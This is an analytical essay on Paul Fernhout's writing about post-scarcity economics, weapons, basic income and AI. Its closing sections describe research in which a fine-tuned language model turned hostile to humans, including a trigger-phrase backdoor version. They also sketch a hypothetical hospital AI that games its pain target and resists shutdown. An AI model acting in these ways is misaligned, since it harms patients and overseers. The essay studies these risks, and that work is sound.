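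Fernhout's fallback argument was that jobs would decline even if demand kept growing, as long as it grew more slowly than productivity. The number of jobs is total output divided by output per worker. If demand grows by 1% a year and output per worker by 3%, jobs fall by about 2% a year and halve in 35 years, unless people work shorter hours. The arithmetic is sound, but whether demand will lag is an empirical question that can't be settled by the examples of iPhones and mansions. Fernhout expected it to lag because he thought truly new kinds of product were rare. He saw the resulting job losses as a reason for a basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work or means.

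### The exchange on automating research

In September 2009 Nathan Cravens, another list member, cited an IBM question-answering project as a sign that researchers would disappear. Bauwens objected that the project was unfinished and that people who mistake "dreams for realities" lose credibility with those who know how hard it is to build working hardware.

Fernhout (2009), in *mass production and p2p production, was ecovillage and communities*, agreed, but thought a different machine, the laboratory robot Adam, mattered more. Adam formed a hypothesis, tested it, analysed the results and started again. Junior biologists he knew in the 1990s had spent most of their day doing this. He did not expect such robots to replace the head of a laboratory anytime soon, but he worried that a laboratory with a fixed budget would buy machines instead of hiring assistants, which would remove the first steps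 of a scientific career. He saw the same risk in essay-marking software, which had saved one professor 200 hours of grading, because marking is among the jobs that support graduate students.

Bauwens (2009) replied under the same title that there is "a world of difference" between automating some research steps and making human research obsolete. Fernhout had predicted only the automation of some steps and its effect on jobs, so the two disagreed less than the reply suggests.

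### The essays and the five economies

Fernhout collected his longer essays on his website, pdfernhout.net. In many of them, he considers how a particular institution would work if its members stopped assuming scarcity.

Fernhout wrote an early open letter to foundations and donors, which a repost titled *Copyright And Patent Policy In a Post-Scarcity Society* dates to 1 January 2001. He sent out a shorter version in 2004 and posted it to the OpenVirgle list in 2008 as *On funding digital public works*. He argues that charities that pay for software or teaching material should require a licence that lets anyone copy and improve it. Copying costs almost nothing on the internet, so a non-profit that charges for access creates an artificial scarcity. Staff could instead earn a living as doctors and lawyers do, by applying freely usable knowledge to each client's case.

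He even compares the sale of such licences to "self-dealing", in which people who run a charity use its property for their own gain. He admits that this may sound far-fetched, and it does stretch the term, since licence fees can also pay for more charitable work. His better argument is the practical one that free projects might do more good than twice as many restricted ones, because other people can build on them. His estimate that each free project could be worth ten to a hundred times as much is, as he says, arbitrary. He also accepts that attention and trust would remain scarce in a post-scarcity economy, which is an important qualification to his claims about prices.

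"Post-Scarcity Princeton", which followed in 2008, reimagines his old university as a more inclusive and compassionate place. It grew out of advice he had given high-school students on the Virgle list, and by August he was calling it a book and partly blaming it for his lack of progress on OSCOMAK. By about 2011, according to World Transformed, he had written similar essays about Google, New York State's public schools, American manufacturing, the Defense Department and the CIA. Another essay, on military robots, contains the best-known version of his argument about abundance.

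In June 2011 Fernhout released a 12-minute video, "Five Interwoven Economies", which offers a more general scheme. An earlier essay had only four economies, and the video adds theft. A tomato can illustrate all five:

| Economy | How someone gets a tomato |
|---|---|
| Subsistence | grows it |
| Gift | receives it from a neighbour |
| Exchange | buys it |
| Planned | gets it through a public school-meals programme |
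| Theft | takes it from someone else's garden |

Fernhout holds that every society mixes these economies and that the balance shifts with culture and technology. A cheap 3D printer would expand subsistence by letting people make more for themselves, and free software is a gift. He expected a breakthrough in clean energy to move activity from exchange to subsistence and gift. This is more plausible than the claim that all prices fall together, because some goods can leave the market while others, such as land, stay in it. But the scheme doesn't measure the size of each economy, so it can't show whether the balance is shifting as he hoped.

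He still depended on exchange when he announced the video. He wrote that he and Kurtz had spent all their resources on free software and free content, and that he was looking for a full-time job. He was selling EvoJazz, their music program, as a phone app, and had promised to release each version under the GPL three years after it went on sale.

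## The argument about abundance, military robots and AI

Fernhout's best-known argument applies his ideas about abundance to weapons. He gave an early version in *no oil crisis?* (Fernhout, 2009), his 15 August reply to Ryan Lanham, a member of the P2P Foundation's research list. Lanham had named mobile phones, jumbo jets and "laser-guided drone-launched anti-terrorist missiles" among the modern inventions worth keeping. Fernhout agreed about "everything except the killer robots". He then listed uses of technology that he called "ironically stupid", because people were fighting over shortages with tools that could end them.

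He returned to the subject in an essay on his website, "Recognizing irony is a key to transcending militarism", and in an interview with World Transformed, which also profiled him. The interview and profile are undated but probably appeared in the second half of 2011 or soon after, because the profile calls his June 2011 video recent and he cites a May 2011 General Electric forecast in the interview. He had already written an essay about drones, which the profile mentions.

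In the interview, Fernhout describes technology as an amplifier, which gives people more power to do whatever they already intend. Robots, AI, biotechnology and nuclear engineering could relieve almost any scarcity. People who fear scarcity turn them into weapons instead, which uses up resources and leaves the shortage in place. He compares them to two thirsty people who have just discovered one of the Great Lakes and try to drown each other in it, afraid that there is not enough water for both. His examples come in pairs:

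| Technology | Use driven by fear of scarcity | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and space engineering | missiles to fight over oil fields | power plants, nuclear or renewable |
| Biotechnology | plagues for ethnic conflicts over farmland | enough food for all sides |
| Robotics | military robots that force people to work like factory robots | factory robots that do the work |
| AI | "sociopathic" financial AIs that corner markets | compassionate AIs that people can ask how to move beyond greed and the fear of poverty |

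Fernhout's AI example had changed since 2009, when the harmful use was spying on people to arrest them and the good use was designing materials, drugs and social policies. His conclusion in the profile was still that the century's biggest problem is "technologies of abundance in the hands of those thinking in terms of scarcity".

### Cheap solar power and the January 2009 drone strike

Fernhout asked why the Middle East still mattered so much to the United States if General Electric expected solar power to be cheaper than nuclear power and fossil fuels by 2015. The company's research director had said in May 2011 that this might happen within three to five years. In his 2009 post, Fernhout had quoted a similar forecast from Wikipedia, that most of the country would reach "grid parity" by 2015, and noted that it came from the oil company BP. Grid parity means that solar electricity costs no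 more than electricity from the grid. For a household, this is easier than matching a power station's costs, because the grid price also covers the wires and the supplier's overheads.

In November 2015, the investment bank Lazard estimated that new solar farms in the United States cost about $50 to $70 per megawatt-hour without subsidies, compared with $52 to $78 for efficient gas plants, $65 to $150 for coal and $97 to $136 for nuclear. The forecast was therefore roughly right for large solar farms. Panels on house roofs cost $184 to $300, well above the average household electricity price of about $127, so most homes had not reached grid parity without subsidies. These figures leave out the cost of storing electricity for the night.

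Even an accurate forecast would not have made Middle Eastern oil unimportant. The United States burns most of its oil in vehicles and makes only about 1% of its electricity from oil, so solar power can replace most of that oil only if the vehicles run on electricity. Fernhout proposed supplying a self-driving electric car to everyone who wanted one, but replacing a national fleet takes many years, however cheap the electricity is.

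He also claimed that one of Obama's first acts as president was to sign an order that led to military robots "allegedly" killing three children in Pakistan. Missiles from US drones did hit two places in Waziristan, in north-west Pakistan, on 23 January 2009, three days after the inauguration. The London *Times* reported at least 15 deaths, and local people said that three of the dead were children. It is more doubtful that Obama signed an order for the strikes, because the CIA had been carrying out drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004 and he was continuing an existing campaign.

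The strike is also a weak example of a fight over scarcity. The campaign's targets were al-Qaeda and the Taliban, and Waziristan is not an oil region. The strike does not show how an independent machine would behave either, because human crews flew the drones and fired the missiles.

Fernhout was right that military robotics was growing quickly. According to Democracy Now!'s *Wired for War*, a February 2009 interview with the defence analyst P. W. Singer, US forces had no ground robots when they entered Iraq in 2003 and as many as 12,000 by 2009. One model, SWORDS, could operate a rifle and a rocket launcher. Others dismantled landmines and roadside bombs, so some military robots already did the protective work Fernhout wanted.

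### Would states stop fighting if there were enough?

The two people in the lake fight because each thinks water is short. If each instead feared that the other was about to attack, telling them how much water there was would not stop the fight.

Joseph Cirincione, an arms-control specialist, says in Thought Economics' *The Role of Nuclear Weapons in Global Security* that nuclear weapons originated in fear. The United States was afraid that Hitler was developing an atomic bomb and wanted one to deter him from using it. The science journalist Horgan argues more generally in *To Abolish Nukes, We Must Abolish War* that nations will want nuclear weapons as long as they fear attack. Horgan wants to abolish the weapons as much as Fernhout does, but thinks the threat of war must end first.

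Status is another motive that abundance does not remove. In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow examined 94 wars since 1648 and attributed more than half of the motives to a desire for standing and less than a tenth to material interests. Assigning motives to rulers takes a lot of judgement, but the gap is large. Fernhout does not appear to have answered this objection. His own remark that Bill Gates and Warren Buffett used their fortunes more for control than for possessions suggests that people can have plenty and still compete for power.

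He does have a partial reply on distrust, which is mutual security: a country becomes safer by making its rivals safer too. He takes the idea from the psychologist Morton Deutsch, who studied how people resolve conflicts. A simple model shows how far abundance and mutual security could help. Suppose two states each choose whether to build infrastructure or to arm. The numbers are invented and show how well the first state does, with higher numbers being better:

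| | Rival builds | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| First state builds | 3 | 0 |
| First state arms | 4 | 1 |

A state does better by arming whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival disarms, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival arms. The rival faces the same choice, so both arm and get 1, although both could have had 3 by disarming.

If abundance makes conquest less rewarding, so that arming against a peaceful rival is worth only 2, then building is the better choice if the rival builds, but arming is still better if the rival arms. If *p* is the probability that the rival builds, building is worth 3*p* on average and arming is worth 1 + *p*. Building is better only when *p* is above one half, so although abundance has made peace possible, each state still needs to trust the other.

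Fernhout's other main idea about security, hard-to-disrupt infrastructure, would reduce the trust needed. If it raised the unarmed state's result against an armed rival from 0 to 0.5, building would be the better choice whenever *p* was above one third. This is probably the strongest argument for his position, though it depends on how much such infrastructure could protect a country from an armed attack.

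Partial disarmament has its own danger. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) explained that missile defences matter more when arsenals are small. If a country had 50 missiles and its rival could shoot down 40, ten would get through. But if the rival first destroyed 15 of the 50 on the ground, it could shoot down the rest, so in a crisis it would be tempted to strike early. Against 1,000 missiles, the same attack would make little difference.

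Fernhout came closest to answering the point about disarmament in an August 2009 post about security. He argued that although the United States entered the Second World War with few weapons, it was strong because it had good factories and an educated, healthy and well-fed population. But unlike Poland, the country had an ocean on either side and more than two years to prepare between the outbreak of war in Europe and Pearl Harbor. It also used those factories to make an enormous number of weapons. The example shows that industry and public health contribute to military strength, not that they can replace it.

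He also suggested using robots to make goods for everyone and sending some free to North Korea. The United States had already tried this on a modest scale, giving North Korea more than $1 billion in food, fuel and other aid between 1995 and 2008. The aid fell far short of abundance and may have saved many lives, but it did not persuade the government to give up nuclear weapons, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. Fernhout does not explain what a country should do if its rival accepts the goods and keeps arming.

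### Intrinsic security and the cost of the remedies

In the August post *Intrinsic Security vs. Extrinsic Security*, Fernhout (2009) explained what he meant by infrastructure that protects people. He borrowed the distinction from software, where programmers have to design security into a system because they can rarely add it successfully at the end. A country that depends on imported oil can post soldiers along the pipelines, which he calls extrinsic security. It can also build intrinsic security by insulating its houses and installing solar panels, so that cutting a pipeline does little harm. He counted healthy people, clean water and friendly neighbours as intrinsic security too, and drew on *Brittle Power*, a 1982 book by Amory and Hunter Lovins about the vulnerability of energy systems.

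He did not object to spending a trillion dollars a year on national security if the money paid for security of this kind. The underlying point is sound, since a network of many small power sources is harder to disable than one large plant. However, solar panels and insulation do not stop an army from occupying land.

His figures also made the change look too easy. He cited "A Solar Grand Plan", a 2008 *Scientific American* article that called for $420 billion in subsidies over about 40 years. Since this was less than half of one year's military budget, he concluded that money was no obstacle to converting the country to solar power "in even one year". But private investors would have had to pay for much of the construction on top of the subsidies. The plan also aimed for solar power to supply only 69% of the country's electricity and 35% of all its energy by 2050.

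In the interview, he said he wanted to redirect the military budget towards secure infrastructure for everyone on Earth and space habitats that could copy and repair themselves. He also proposed a basic income of $2,000 a month "per person everywhere". For the 2011 population of seven billion, that would cost $168 trillion a year. He had put world output at about $10,500 per person in 2008, so the payments would have been more than twice what the world produced.

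He may have had the United States mainly in mind, because he described the payment as Social Security and Medicare for all ages. For 311 million Americans it would have cost about $7.5 trillion a year, nearly half of the country's output. The net cost would be lower, because much of the money would return in taxes from people who did not need it and the payment could replace some existing benefits. But an entire trillion-dollar military budget would cover only about $270 per person per month, with nothing left for solar panels or habitats. In 2009 he had pointed to Alaska, which pays residents an annual dividend from its oil wealth. The dividend that year was $1,305.

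Fernhout cared more about changing how people think than about any single payment or project. He wanted public investment in free software for sensemaking, including tools for analysing public issues and simulating alternative economies. He expected people who used these tools to produce stories, songs and teaching materials about abundance, which would change more minds. World Transformed reports his complaint that governments spend their intelligence budgets mostly on stealing secrets from other nations, when they could help citizens understand their choices.

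The couple's trial of Rakontu, their story-sharing program, was too small to show whether such tools change anyone's views. If technology amplifies whatever people already intend, sensemaking software should do so too. A group that fears its neighbours could use even excellent software to gather evidence against them.

### From accidents to intentions

Fernhout worried about intelligent machines before he made his argument about scarcity. *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?* (Fernhout, 2008) contains an essay he wrote as a graduate student around 1992. The title refers to *Mind Children*, the book Hans Moravec was writing when Fernhout spent nine months visiting the Carnegie Mellon robot laboratory, in 1986 by this account. A researcher there told him that intelligent robots would replace humans within about fifty years, and thought this was good. Fernhout was especially afraid that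 machines would exterminate humanity and then die out themselves.

He found some reassurance in the hydra, a freshwater animal about five millimetres long. It has no brain, yet its kind has survived for at least tens of millions of years. Intelligent machines would have little reason to spend resources wiping it out. In what he called his worst case, humans would live among the machines much as cockroaches live in cities, occasionally gnawing through something important but mostly ignored.

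This is too optimistic for a worst case. Humans have unintentionally driven many species to extinction by clearing forests and draining wetlands. Machines seeking land or energy could do the same to people. Fernhout acknowledged part of the problem, noting that humans and intelligent machines might share more needs than machines and hydra do.

His best case was a self-copying space habitat with built-in rules for protecting life. He did not expect the rules to stop every machine from going rogue, and thought people might eventually have to negotiate with some that did. In 1992 he suggested that all this might take 5,000 to 500,000 years, but by 2008 he expected people to face these questions within fifty years, or even twenty.

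At the time of the World Transformed profile, he still thought accidental malevolence was an important concern, but he saw a bigger danger in what people deliberately build. He compared AI to dogs. Any dog may bite its owner by accident, but an owner who breeds and trains dogs to bite other people is much more likely to be bitten. Money spent on biting dogs also can't be spent on dogs that herd sheep or carry things.

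The change was in emphasis. Fernhout had already mentioned the Defense Department's funding of robotics in his 1992 essay as a reason to fear hostile machines, and he blamed the military's encouragement of "vicious killing machines" for his leaving the field.

Experiments with language models have since given the dog comparison some support. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to humans, including some in favour of AI enslaving them. The original model gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

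Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The harm therefore seems to have spread because the examples showed an assistant secretly working against its user, not because of the flawed code alone. This fits Fernhout's emphasis on intentions, but it also suggests that a machine trained to fight might not turn on its owners if its training presented the fighting as legitimate. In another version, the model learned to write flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared. Its other bad behaviour also appeared only with that phrase, so its owner could easily have mistaken it for a safe model.

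The effects of good training can spread too. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in a model that had gone wrong in this way. But that model had behaved well before, so the result does not show that a few kind examples could make a new AI compassionate, or keep it compassionate as it became more capable.

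Neither study tests military robots. The researchers measured what language models wrote in answer to questions. A drone may have only software for steering and recognising targets, with no general picture of people that bad training could distort. A weapon controlled by a language model would be closer to what the researchers studied, but hostile answers to questions would still not show how often it would attack its own side. A proper test would be to train one copy of a robot for combat and another for peaceful work, then compare their behaviour in situations that neither was trained for.

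Fernhout concludes that the direction people take into a singularity, a supposed future point when machine intelligence makes change too fast to foresee, may largely determine how they come out of it. He therefore wanted to deal with injustice and militarism first, and feared it would be too late if people waited for better technology to make these problems easier. His argument is plausible for the early stages, because whoever pays for an AI chooses its tasks and gets the first use of its abilities.

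People who want an AI to reduce suffering still have to turn that wish into something a machine can learn, and they may get it wrong. A hospital AI trained to lower patients' reported pain might learn to sedate them or to discourage complaints. It might also resist being switched off, since it could not lower anyone's pain afterwards. Fernhout's doubts in 1992 about built-in rules suggest that he understood the difficulty, but he does not describe how to make an AI compassionate or how to check that it is. He also expects whatever people make to grow far beyond its original purpose, so it is unclear why its original values would last.

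His most recent known post with AI in its title is *Google April Fools for 2018 and reflections on AI*, which he sent to the old Virgle list on 10 April 2018. No known statement by Fernhout on AI dates from 2022 or later.
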